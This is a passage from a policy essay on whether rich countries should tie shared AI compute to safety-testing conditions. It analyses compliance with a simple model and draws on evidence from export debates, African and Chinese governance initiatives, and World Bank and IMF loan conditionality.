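All of these plans require rich countries to give something away. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives for doing so. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a supplier may want allies, export markets or wider acceptance of safety standards.

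Safety conditions are part of the geopolitical motive for sharing AI resources. Supplying states would have to provide compute, access to models or a share of the profits, and in return recipients would have to take part in agreements to reduce risk. Dennis and colleagues compare several possible arrangements and think it may be important to verify that development practices are safe, but they do not settle on who would certify this. The most direct gains for poorer countries would be cheaper resources and help in building their own AI industries.

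The motives can conflict. A supplier might require the recipient to use only the supplier's cloud, or forbid it from developing a competing model, and either term would undermine the recipient's self-determination. The supplier might also break its promise. A country that had planned its hospitals or schools around the promised compute could then be worse off than if it had never signed. This is a good reason to bind both sides, for example with a fixed supply schedule that the supplier can suspend only after an independent body finds a breach.

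Support for linking safety with access has grown. In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) called the idea that shared access might persuade states to join a safety regime "more speculative". *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) is built on access "under conditions of safety". The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) argues that binding rules on extreme risks will not win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. The foundation would limit those rules to the most capable systems and leave data policy, industrial strategy and the regulation of ordinary AI uses to each country.

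### The bargain as a small model

A simple model shows when such a bargain would hold. Suppose the supply is worth *V* to the recipient, a rival's offer is worth *R*, and obeying the safety condition costs *k*. The cost includes money, delay and any political embarrassment. A recipient that intends to obey will accept if what remains is at least as good as the rival's offer:

> *V* − *k* ≥ *R*

Once the chips have arrived, the recipient decides whether to keep its promise. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects a breach, *w* the chance that the supplier then punishes it, and *L* the value the recipient would lose. It complies if obeying costs no more than the loss it expects from cheating:

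> *k* ≤ *d* × *w* × *L*

In this example, *V* = 100, *R* = 85, *d* = 0.6, *w* = 0.5 and *L* = 40. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

> Acceptance: *k* ≤ 100 − 85 = 15
>
> Compliance: *k* ≤ 0.6 × 0.5 × 40 = 12

The supplier can therefore ask for a condition that lowers the recipient's payoff by up to 12. If the condition lowers it by 14, an honest recipient will still sign, because it gets 86 by complying and 85 by refusing. After delivery, though, cheating gains the recipient 14 and carries an expected loss of only 12.

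A recipient that plans to cheat from the start is an even bigger problem. It expects to keep 100 − 12 = 88, which is also more than the rival's 85, so it would sign any condition, however demanding. A government's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that it will comply.

If the rival improves its offer to 95, the recipient will reject any safety requirements that cost it more than 5. Only one number changes at a time in the table.

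| Change | Highest cost an honest recipient accepts | Highest cost it obeys | Highest cost that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| *R* rises to 95 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| *d* falls to 0.3 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| *w* falls to 0.2 | 15 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| *L* falls to 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| *V* rises to 110 | 25 | 12 | 12 |

The last row poses a problem for benefit sharing. A more generous offer persuades more countries to join, but it improves compliance only if the supplier can take the extra benefit back. A gift of chips raises *V* but may leave *L* unchanged, while a yearly allowance of cloud time raises both.

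The proposals affect different variables in the model. Export controls shared by many suppliers lower *R*. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues suggest would raise *d*, and it would lower *k* because the recipient would not have to build its own inspectorate. Their rule that certified countries must enforce the bans is meant to raise *w*. Belfield thinks *L* would stay high because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. A country that wanted to keep up with the leading developers could not stockpile enough hardware to ignore a later cut-off. Old chips might be good enough for a country that only wants to run a crop-advice service, and *L* would then be smaller.

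*R* and *L* are also connected. If a rival is ready to replace the supplier after a breach, the recipient loses little beyond the cost of switching. A good rival offer can therefore weaken a condition both at signing and after delivery.

The closest evidence on *R* comes from what happened to Western loan conditions once Chinese lenders offered an alternative. Countries now choose between proprietary American AI systems and open-weight Chinese models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A government that can download a good model may need less from any supplier, whereas borrowers for roads and dams had no such option. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative tend to push users towards smugglers, informal channels and providers outside Western rules. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's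 Federal District, expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where auditors can see what they do.

The value of *d* depends on how well inspectors, usage records and the chips themselves can reveal an unreported training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that Belfield's plan and several others rely on technical checks, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. Development banks and nuclear suppliers have both had to decide whether to punish a partner they wanted to keep, so their record can help in estimating *w*. *L* depends on how fast the hardware ages, how hard it is to switch suppliers and how much a lender can recover from a government in default.

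The model leaves out a lot. Some governments want their AI models tested anyway, so *k* could be close to zero for them. A real government also consists of several ministries with different interests, and it may care about its reputation in later deals. Even a condition that passes both tests may not make any AI model safer.

### What the proposals assume

All the plans that rely on withholding chips assume that a few countries will keep controlling the supply. The evidence for this was strong when O'Keefe and Belfield wrote in 2024. A single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain. Belfield noted that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each item on the list of controlled nuclear goods has six to 59. But O'Keefe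 pointed out that Chinese companies had already made better chips with older machines than many observers expected. If China built an independent supply, he wrote, his plan would be "seriously weakened" unless China joined.

The suppliers also have to agree with each other. Trager and colleagues point to existing export-control groups with a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another. Members of a similar group for AI would have to keep to that policy while competing for sales, and they would also need to regulate AI at home. Belfield's starting point included an executive order that made American developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A supplier without comparable rules at home would find it harder to ask a recipient for them.

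Agreement between the United States and China looks even further away. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers the 2026 meetings, including one where France included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. OpenAI has backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but one company's support does not commit the two governments to refusing the same customers.

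Finally, the parties need tests that they all accept. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of the treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that the suggested thresholds for oversight ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The tests were also immature. Slightly rewording a question could change a model's score considerably, and no list of tests could cover every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

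A contract can still require a particular test and penalise a developer who skips it. A supplier would find it harder to withhold chips because of the result, since the recipient could object that the test was unreliable or that the supplier chose it to protect its own companies. Certifying countries avoids part of this dispute, since an inspector can establish whether a regulator exists, has staff and checks its licence holders without declaring any model safe. But the regulator would still need a test it could defend to the developer when deciding which models to allow.

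## Two cases against supplier conditions: lost markets and lost sovereignty

Better tests would answer only some of the objections to safety conditions. Some critics, mostly American, want to sell AI infrastructure abroad quickly and with only security conditions, because a supplier that asks for more may lose the sale to China. Others, mostly in recipient countries, think that governments and regional bodies should write the rules for AI used in their territory. Neither group wants a foreign lender to decide which models a Kenyan data centre has to test, though they agree on little else.

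### Selling early

The Trump administration takes the plainest export-first position. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, said that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He argued that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered them loans, technical volunteers and help for local AI companies, and asked for no model testing in return. The administration still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration, according to Brookings (2026).

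The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the first supplier of a country's AI infrastructure may keep that position for a long time. A government that wanted to switch would have to buy new machines, move its software and retrain its staff. Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* urges the United States to sell before China has enough chips to export, which it estimates is a few years away. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* adds that data centres are probably harder to replace than models, because they cost the most and are difficult to resell.

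The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, prefers selling cloud services to selling hardware. A cloud customer depends on the provider's software as well as its chips, so a Chinese competitor would have to replace both. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and puts American companies' output at about 11 million. That is 14 to 55 times as many, although the American figure is a projection from 2023 and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in performance.

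Supporters of safety conditions can use the same numbers. If China cannot yet export many chips, a recipient that wants a large cluster has few other sellers, and American suppliers can ask for more now than they could in five years. Lock-in is also a reason to settle the terms at the start, because a supplier that added a testing duty once the customer could no longer leave would be forcing a change to the deal. In the model from the previous section, lock-in raises *L*, the value a recipient loses if the supplier punishes a breach, so the recipient has more reason to comply with what it signed. A careful government would foresee this and might refuse to become so dependent.

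### Would a testing clause lose the sale?

Carnegie worries mainly about price, since Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. Chinese state banks also lend with few explicit political conditions, though they may have unstated expectations about the borrower's foreign policy. Chinese companies advertise to these markets more actively, too. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models handle 119 languages and dialects, compared with twelve for Meta's Llama 4. Carnegie is unsure whether the Chinese models are that much better or Alibaba just markets its models more boldly.

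A buyer could switch to Chinese AI models much more easily than to Chinese chips. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and an open-weight model. Huawei and iFlytek list nearly 70 countries as sales destinations for one of these machines, but IFP could not establish that anyone outside China had bought one. Each machine has 16 chips, so one sale to each country would total about 1,120 chips. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Those users are mostly choosing for themselves, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a ministry would buy.

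A government that wants to run a chatbot for farmers can therefore find a Chinese substitute today, but one that wants to train a large model would have more trouble. This suggests that suppliers would lose fewer sales if they required testing only for large training runs than if they imposed rules on everyday use.

Export supporters already propose stricter conditions than a narrow testing duty, which is another reason to doubt that such a duty would drive buyers away. Carnegie would ask recipients to align their enforcement of export controls with America's and follow security standards. Local companies that receive many chips would have to remove Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries. Replacing a network is expensive, while a duty to test models trained above a high threshold would cost most customers nothing. Carnegie expects buyers to accept its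 conditions but warns that "maximal" ones, such as a full break with the Chinese economy, would probably backfire.

Conditions can also put buyers off for reasons other than cost. Leicht warns that a contract forbidding a switch to Chinese technology could offend a government that cares about its independence, even if it had no plans to switch. A testing clause could have the same effect if it looked like foreign supervision. Supporters of conditions answer that the wording and scope can reduce the offence. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, makes a related case for security conditions, arguing that controls aimed at chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse would hurt American sales less than blanket restrictions on dozens of countries.

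Some deals also fail for reasons unrelated to conditions. The data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya had reportedly not started construction by September 2025, and IFP attributes this partly to a lack of paying customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the American government may support deals that companies would have made anyway. Officials could get little in exchange for such support, because a company that doesn't need it has no reason to accept a testing clause to get it.

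### Does good practice travel with the technology?

Supporters of exports also think an American presence abroad would improve safety even without contractual safety requirements. Carnegie expects American companies to bring better data-centre security and safeguards against misuse. It also expects the US government to know more about what foreign developers are doing and to have more influence when other governments draft rules on privacy and model safety. Improvement is plausible in practices the American companies control, such as checking who their customers are. It is less clear why using Microsoft's servers would lead a local developer to start testing its models for dangerous abilities, and Carnegie gives no example of this.

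IFP at least proposes to measure the effect by having the US government count the foreign partners that adopt American standards, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also suggests adding a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit" to export packages, with software for running tests and hardware for hosting the model. An importing government could use the toolkit to check whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons, how easily users can get around its safeguards, and whether it complies with local law. Technology that keeps data encrypted during processing would let that government test a closed American model without seeing the model's weights.

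IFP aims to make buyers trust American models, and using the toolkit would be voluntary. Supporters of conditions could go further by paying local staff to run the tests and requiring developers to submit their own models before release. This requirement would be much easier to accept if it came with the equipment and salaries. A poor country that received only the requirement would have to ignore it or hire foreign consultants.

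### The safeguards that exporters would keep

Few export supporters outside the government want to sell without any controls. CNAS (2025) calls for AI exports to rest on "effective national security standards". IFP's more detailed list would require companies that give foreign countries direct access to a lot of compute to submit security plans, keep records, limit resale and let American officials inspect their sites. In places with a smuggling problem, chips would also have to report their location. Small orders would face few restrictions. Neither IFP's list nor Carnegie's requires recipients to test the models they train.

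These controls are hard to reconcile with the American sales pitch. Kratsios told the New Delhi audience that American companies build the infrastructure and "it's yours". But IFP recommends cloud services run by American companies, partly because the operator can see basic patterns of use and cut customers off. A buyer who knew of both positions would have good reason to ask who could shut the infrastructure off.

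The American government distrusts some of the markets that exporters most want. Carnegie and IFP both name Brazil and Indonesia as priorities. But both countries are on the November chip rule's list for extra licensing (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

### Rules written at home

Many governments want AI infrastructure partly to depend less on the countries that supply it. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) counted nearly 130 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in some 30 countries in November 2024. India's technology ministry defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to "independently develop and manage AI technologies", so that it controls its data and can meet local needs. Brazil's 2024 national AI plan budgeted about 23 billion reais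 over four years, including money for a public supercomputer and for models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data.

These governments object to foreign suppliers making the rules, but not necessarily to conditions themselves. India shares out subsidised computing time from several providers, which gives its officials a say in who gets it and for what purpose. They could require an Indian start-up to test its model before receiving more time, and the start-up would be answering to its own government. Gomes, the Brazilian government adviser, wants cloud services to be monitored as well as subsidised.

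One reason is that countries fear losing access. Chavez points out that Washington's version of sovereignty lets a country decide how to set up and use its AI systems, but does not guarantee that the underlying chips, models and cloud services will stay available or give the country a right to move elsewhere if American policy changes. American courts can also order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. In 2026 the American government issued an export directive on Anthropic's models that a Just Security article called "unprecedented" in its breadth. A safety condition would give a foreign government one more reason to cut off a service that hospitals or schools might be using.

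Supporters of conditions can answer this by limiting the penalty. If a developer released an untested model, the supplier could suspend that developer's training jobs and leave everyone else's services running. As with the fixed supply schedule suggested earlier, an independent body would first have to determine that a breach had occurred. These limits would make the condition safer for recipients but also weaker, since a government that protected the developer would lose little.

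History is another reason for distrust. In the 1980s and 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank required indebted governments to cut spending, sell state companies and open their markets, a policy known as structural adjustment. Finance ministries often had little choice but to accept terms drafted by officials in Washington. A loan that required a borrower to set up an AI regulator designed abroad would resemble that policy. Supporters of conditions reply that a test for biological-weapons abilities intrudes much less on a country's politics than a cut to food subsidies. That is true of a narrow clause, but structural adjustment terms also grew longer and more detailed over time, so a recipient could reasonably want a limit on how far an AI clause could expand.

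Recipients also object to obeying rules they had no part in writing. A report from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai warns that poorer countries may end up in "passive rule-taking" and continue to supply data and buy other people's products. Kratsios made a similar complaint from the American side when he criticised the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule for putting countries like India in a second tier.

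Jointly written standards would answer much of this objection. The supplier could propose tests for dangers that cross borders, and the recipient's regulator could add tests for local ones. A regional body could negotiate a standard clause for all its members, so that a small country wouldn't have to bargain alone with a large lender. Drafting would take longer, and export supporters would say that China could win the contract in the meantime.

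### The African safety agenda

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) detail what local ownership could involve. They argue that foreign powers, first colonial states and now partly technology companies, have long undermined African sovereignty, and that Africa therefore has good reason to control its own technology. They are as wary of China as of the United States. They mention a 2020 report that hackers suspected of being Chinese took camera footage from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. China denied the allegation.

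Their list of risks is much wider than the one in the invented loan clause. It includes AI-altered audio during Kenya's 2022 election, deepfakes and hate speech in Ethiopia's Tigray war, and voice cloning in mobile-money fraud. It also covers models that work badly because their training data is mostly Western, the loss of call-centre jobs, and electronic waste. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and cyberattacks and still cause all these problems.

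The lists do overlap. Segun and colleagues worry about extremist groups using open-source models and about AI tools that find weaknesses in government websites. An African regulator might well want the same tests as a Western lender, plus tests in Swahili or Oromo.

The paper acknowledges that little capacity exists. It cites the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looked for evidence in three areas: government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. Of the 41 African countries assessed, 11 (26.8 percent) showed some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in at least one area, and only Kenya showed it in all three. The researchers found no such activity in the other 30 countries.

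These figures cover November 2021 to November 2023, so they miss the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework, both from 2024. But countries needed little evidence to be counted. Kenya's evidence included a passage in its Digital Masterplan calling for a future AI plan that would ensure safety. A country could be among the 11 without employing anyone able to test a model. The gap seems to be more in technical capacity than in lawmaking, since 36 of the continent's 54 countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime.

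Segun and colleagues want African institutions to fill this gap. Their five proposals are:

- an approach based on human rights that protects the people most exposed to harm;
- an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models and study regional risks;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages;
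- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The forum would negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent, seeking fair terms and stronger safeguards for African users. Suppliers would therefore have some of the duties. For example, a cloud company might have to show that its model refuses dangerous requests in Hausa before it could sell to African governments. Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, who helped write this plan, also helped write the benefit-sharing framework that makes access to AI depend on safety, so African ownership and conditional access are compatible.

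Compute deals could support the agenda directly. According to the agenda, a shortage of compute makes it hard for African groups to run automated tests on leading models, and the new institute should seek access to advanced machines. A supplier could reserve part of each data centre for the institute. One percent of a centre with 1,000 chips would be equivalent to ten chips running all year, enough to test many open-weight models. The supplier could also pay for evaluators at the institute. Developers might accuse the evaluators of serving the supplier if it paid them directly, so it would be better to send the money through the African Union under a multi-year contract.

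Local control has its own risks. Segun and colleagues report that Ugandan police used facial recognition to track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, and that activists in Zimbabwe fear similar surveillance. They don't assume that an African government will protect its citizens from AI. Their human-rights approach would limit governments as well as companies, which most arguments for sovereignty don't demand. A supplier that deferred to the recipient's government would leave its citizens without the protection Segun and colleagues want.

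### What China offers

China presents itself as the supplier that respects other countries' choices. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, it asks those who provide AI abroad to respect the recipient's sovereignty and obey its laws, and it opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, promises to help countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI "suited to their national conditions", in Sinocism's translation.

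President Xi Jinping made more specific promises in July 2026, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). Over five years, China will provide 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries. It will also set up AI application centres with the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and four other groups, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The training is modest, since each of the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, would get fewer than eight places a year if they shared them equally.

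The Chinese government published a plan for AI cooperation on the same day. LexisNexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists eight initiatives, including wider access to computing power, joint work on rules and standards, and cooperation on AI safety. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) reads the plan as the agenda for a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

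Twenty-nine countries founded that organisation in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It is outside the UN system, and its founders include Indonesia, Brazil, Ethiopia and Cameroon, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports ten African and twelve Asian members. Togo signed two weeks later, along with Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The World Bank financed Togo's national data centre, so membership evidently does not stop a government from dealing with Western lenders.

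The foreign ministry's summary of the founding agreement names safe and fair AI as an aim but mentions no duty to test models. Still, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that this was his first known warning about loss of control specifically from AI. Xi also opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security, probably a criticism of American export controls.

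Others in the same forum doubt how much the offer will achieve. Kendra Schaefer sees the new organisation as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks it will appeal to governments tired of following other people's rules, but points out that China's earlier attempts to create such bodies have not been very successful. Xiaomeng Lu says China still places only modest requirements on general-purpose models.

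Supporters of conditions can also question how much independence China's offer provides. A recipient that builds its public services on Chinese chips and models would depend on decisions made in Beijing. Schaefer expects China to tighten testing before release and limit what its companies can publish. Chinese tests might then determine which models an African government could get, and that government would have no part in writing the tests.

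Stricter Chinese rules could also weaken the export-first argument. If China and the United States both required developers to test large models, a recipient could not avoid the requirement by changing suppliers. Lu thinks AI safety may be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests overlap. An agreement between them would make conditions easier to enforce, but recipients would have even less say in those conditions unless they joined the negotiations.

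### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements depend on facts that can be checked. Export supporters predict that extra conditions will drive buyers away, but buyers also compare price, financing and speed. The best evidence would come from recipients that had two similar offers and chose between them mainly because of the conditions. Too few AI deals exist to study this way, but development lenders have decades of cases.

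Nobody knows how long lock-in will last either. Each time ageing chips need replacing, the buyer has a chance to leave and the supplier has a chance to change the terms. IFP wants the government to collect renewal rates for cloud contracts, which would show how often buyers leave. Comparing countries that have American data centres with similar countries that don't could test whether good practice spreads by itself. If it does, developers and regulators in the countries with the data centres should have started testing models sooner.

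The argument over sovereignty depends partly on whether outside conditions build local institutions or replace them. A lender that requires testing might pay for a national laboratory that keeps operating after the loan ends, or it might get a foreign consultant's report that no one in the ministry reads.

Finally, the two sides are often concerned with different models. Supplier conditions on training address dangers from models that recipients build themselves. If most harm in poorer countries comes from foreign models that people there download or rent, requiring tests of local training runs would prevent little of it, and the African proposal to put duties on suppliers would prevent more.

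## Do loan conditions change what borrowers do?

A testing duty is useful only if someone still carries it out years after the parties sign. Development lenders have faced this problem since structural adjustment lending began in 1980, and economists have checked whether borrowers made the promised reforms. Borrowers often did not, and the lender paid anyway. Lenders have had more success when they asked for something quick and easy to see, but the results often did not last.

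### How a policy loan works

A project loan pays for something specific, such as a road or a data centre. A policy loan goes into the government's general budget, and in return the government agrees to a list of reforms. Traditionally, the two sides negotiate the list, the lender's board approves the loan, and the lender pays it in instalments called tranches. Before each tranche, the lender's staff check whether the government has met the conditions for it. If it hasn't, the lender can delay the payment, cancel it, or waive the unmet conditions and pay anyway.

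*UK cuts through World Bank spin on conditionality* (2005), by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the World Bank and the IMF, describes three kinds of loan requirement. The borrower must complete "prior actions" before it gets any money. "Triggers" include reforms that it must make during one lending programme to qualify for the next. The Bank does not tie payments directly to "benchmarks", but it can suspend payments if progress is too slow. For AI, a prior action might be a law that makes developers report large training runs, a trigger might be hiring ten evaluators, and a benchmark might be testing more of the country's models each year. In a World Bank survey, 75 percent of the borrowing authorities that responded did not distinguish between the three types.

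Paying a loan in tranches gives the lender something to withhold, but it has often just made loans late. The Evaluation Cooperation Group, a network of development banks' evaluation offices, describes such delays at the Asian Development Bank (ADB). A 2001 evaluation found that nearly three-quarters of the ADB's policy loans had paid out late and that the bank had cancelled 11 percent of final tranches. The later tranches carried too many complicated conditions. A reform programme for banks in Laos took six years instead of three, and Bangladesh received the last payment of a 2007 governance loan in 2018, about seven years late.

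The ADB and most other development banks have since moved to a series of smaller loans. For each loan, the government completes a set of reforms, receives a single payment and then starts on the reforms for the next one. The lender pays only for completed reforms, but a government that does not plan to borrow again has less reason to keep them in place.

### Why lenders pay after a breach

Lenders can also have reasons not to withhold money. A lender that wants to help poor people will be reluctant to cut off a poor country, and the borrower knows this, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma. The lender's staff also have their careers to think about. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) quotes a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, who wrote that agencies measure results by the amount they pay out. By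 the time anyone evaluates a project, most of the people responsible for it have moved to other jobs.

A lender may also pay so that the borrower can repay older loans, a practice economists call defensive lending. Suppose a government owes a bank $40 million this year and is waiting for a $60 million tranche. If the bank withholds the tranche, the government may miss its repayment, and the bank will have to explain a bad loan. If the bank pays, it gets two-thirds of the money back within the year. A compute lender could face a similar choice, since a half-built data centre earns no money to repay the loan.

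Businesses can add to the pressure on a lender to keep paying. Ravi Kanbur, who once represented the World Bank in Ghana, recalled local and foreign companies asking the Bank to release a loan instalment because the government would otherwise pay them late. If a loan were for a data centre, the construction company, the chip seller and the cloud operator might all want the lender to keep paying after the borrower breached a condition.

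Politics may also affect whether lenders enforce their conditions. Kilby's *The political economy of conditionality* studied World Bank payments to 97 countries with structural adjustment loans between 1984 and 2005. Kilby could not see the exact terms of each loan, so he used inflation and exchange rates as rough signs of compliance. He counted a country as a friend of the United States if it voted with the Americans more often on the UN votes that Washington called important than on UN votes in general. Countries that were not friends received smaller payments when their inflation was higher, but inflation made no significant difference to payments to friends. Kilby compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result.

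Friends of the United States made up 87 percent of the observations. If Kilby's measure is right, the Bank enforced its conditions on only a small minority of borrowers. The measure is crude, though, because inflation can rise after a drought or an oil shock even if the government keeps its promises. Randall Stone, whom Kilby cites, found a similar pattern at the IMF, where suspensions of lending to African countries were shorter for those that mattered to the United States, France or Britain. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter, Cormier and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the related claim that allies of powerful members get easier conditions in the first place. It considers more than the number of conditions, which is a poor guide to how demanding a loan is.

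Political favouritism would be a serious problem for compute deals, because suppliers often choose recipients for political reasons. The United States would find it hardest to punish a government it was trying to keep from buying Chinese technology. In the earlier model, the chance that the supplier punishes a detected breach (*w*) would be lowest in the countries the supplier most wants as partners.

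The ADB's record allows a very rough guess at *w*. Suppose half of its loans had a breach and the bank cancelled final tranches only for that reason:

> 11% of final tranches cancelled ÷ 50% of loans with a breach = 22%

That is close to the case in which *w* falls to 0.2 and the highest cost at which the recipient still complies drops from 12 to 4.8. Long delays also hurt borrowers, so the deterrent was probably stronger.

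In *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it?*, Svensson (2003) suggests that a donor promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each one performs. This would make punishment easier, because the donor could pay one country less without leaving money unspent. Cloud time would suit this arrangement well. A supplier could set aside a pool for five countries and give more of it to those whose regulators had tested local models. Svensson recognises that the recipients could agree not to compete, and that managers at the donor agency might resist losing their discretion.

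### Why borrowers promise what they won't do

Governments often take policy loans because they need the money. The ADB's evaluators found that policy lending rose with budget deficits, and officials in Indonesia and the Philippines told the evaluators that they based their loan requests on how much budget financing they needed. A finance minister with a large deficit has good reason to accept a loan's conditions and hope that the lender will later waive them.

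The people who sign a loan agreement may also lack the power to meet its conditions. A minister can promise a law that parliament then rejects. In a compute deal, a digital ministry eager for chips might agree to test every model trained in the new data centre, but the army might then refuse to let anyone test its models.

A government that already wants a reform has a better reason to accept conditions, because it can use the loan to stop a later government or a powerful industry from undoing the reform. Dollar and Svensson call this a "commitment technology". An AI regulator could similarly point to the loan agreement when a large local developer asked for an exemption. But the developer would have to believe that the lender would stop paying, which is hard to believe of a lender that often grants waivers.

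### The sceptical studies

Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye published one of the first large studies of World Bank policy lending, *Aid and Power*, in 1991. In case studies of nine countries, they found that governments did not meet a large share of the loan conditions and that the Bank often kept lending.

The IMF's own evaluators later examined its structural conditions, which cover laws and institutions rather than budget totals. Borrowers met 54 percent of them, and less than 33 percent of those that called for deep reforms, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF conditionality high effectiveness low* (2008). About 40 percent of reforms stalled and 5 percent were reversed, and these figures were almost the same whether borrowers had met the condition on time, late or not at all. IMF staff objected that this was the wrong way to judge their programmes. Still, a government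 could set up an AI testing office to satisfy a lender and then give it no AI systems to test.

Dollar and Svensson studied why some reform programmes succeed and others fail. They used 220 programmes that the World Bank's evaluators had judged, 36 percent of them as failures. The evaluators considered not just whether the government had met each condition but also whether the larger reform, such as freer trade, had happened. The table gives averages for the 182 programmes with the fullest data.

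| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Government crises during the programme | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Staff weeks spent preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising it | 69 | 101 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |

Domestic politics made a large difference. Other things being equal, a newly elected government had about a 95 percent chance of success, compared with about 65 percent for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Adding conditions or lending more money did not seem to help.

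Failed programmes got nearly 50 percent more supervision time from staff, probably because staff spend more time on loans that are already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Dollar and Svensson used facts such as a country's region and population, which influenced how much staff time a loan got but did not seem to affect its success directly. They looked only at the differences in staff time that these facts could explain. Neither preparation nor supervision had a significant effect on success, and they concluded that the role of donors is "to identify reformers not to create them".

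This is weaker evidence against supervision than it sounds. The estimated effect was −0.87 with a standard error of about 1.3, so the data are compatible with supervision doing a lot of good or harm. Every programme in the sample also came with a loan, so, as Dollar and Svensson point out, their study cannot show whether governments reform more with conditional loans than without them.

Easterly (2004), in *What did structural adjustment adjust?*, studied countries that borrowed repeatedly. The 20 countries that received the most policy loans between 1980 and 1999 averaged 19 loans from the World Bank and the IMF, and Argentina received 30. Comparing borrowers with other countries is difficult because governments tend to seek these loans when their economies are in trouble. Easterly compares them to hospital patients, who are sicker than people in the street even though hospitals don't make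 them sick. But a patient who needs several doses of a medicine should get better as the treatment continues, so Easterly checked whether economies improved as countries received more loans.

In one study, an economy counted as badly distorted if it had inflation above 40 percent, an exchange rate more than 40 percent too high, a large black market in foreign currency, or interest rates far below inflation. About half of the observations met this test no matter how many loans the country had already received. Distortions became less common across the developing world during these years, but countries with ten loans improved no more than countries with few or none. A separate estimate of the loans' causal effect also showed no improvement in policy or growth.

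Easterly's method makes it hard to separate the effect of extra loans from the general trend, because a country's total number of loans can only rise over time. He accepts that Zambia, where income per person shrank by about 2 percent a year despite 18 loans, might have done worse without them. But he asks why lenders kept making new loans to governments that had not met the conditions of earlier ones.

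All of this research deals with much bigger demands than a narrow AI testing clause. But such a clause would also have few supporters in many countries, and a government might see no benefit to itself in enforcing it.

### Studies that found an effect

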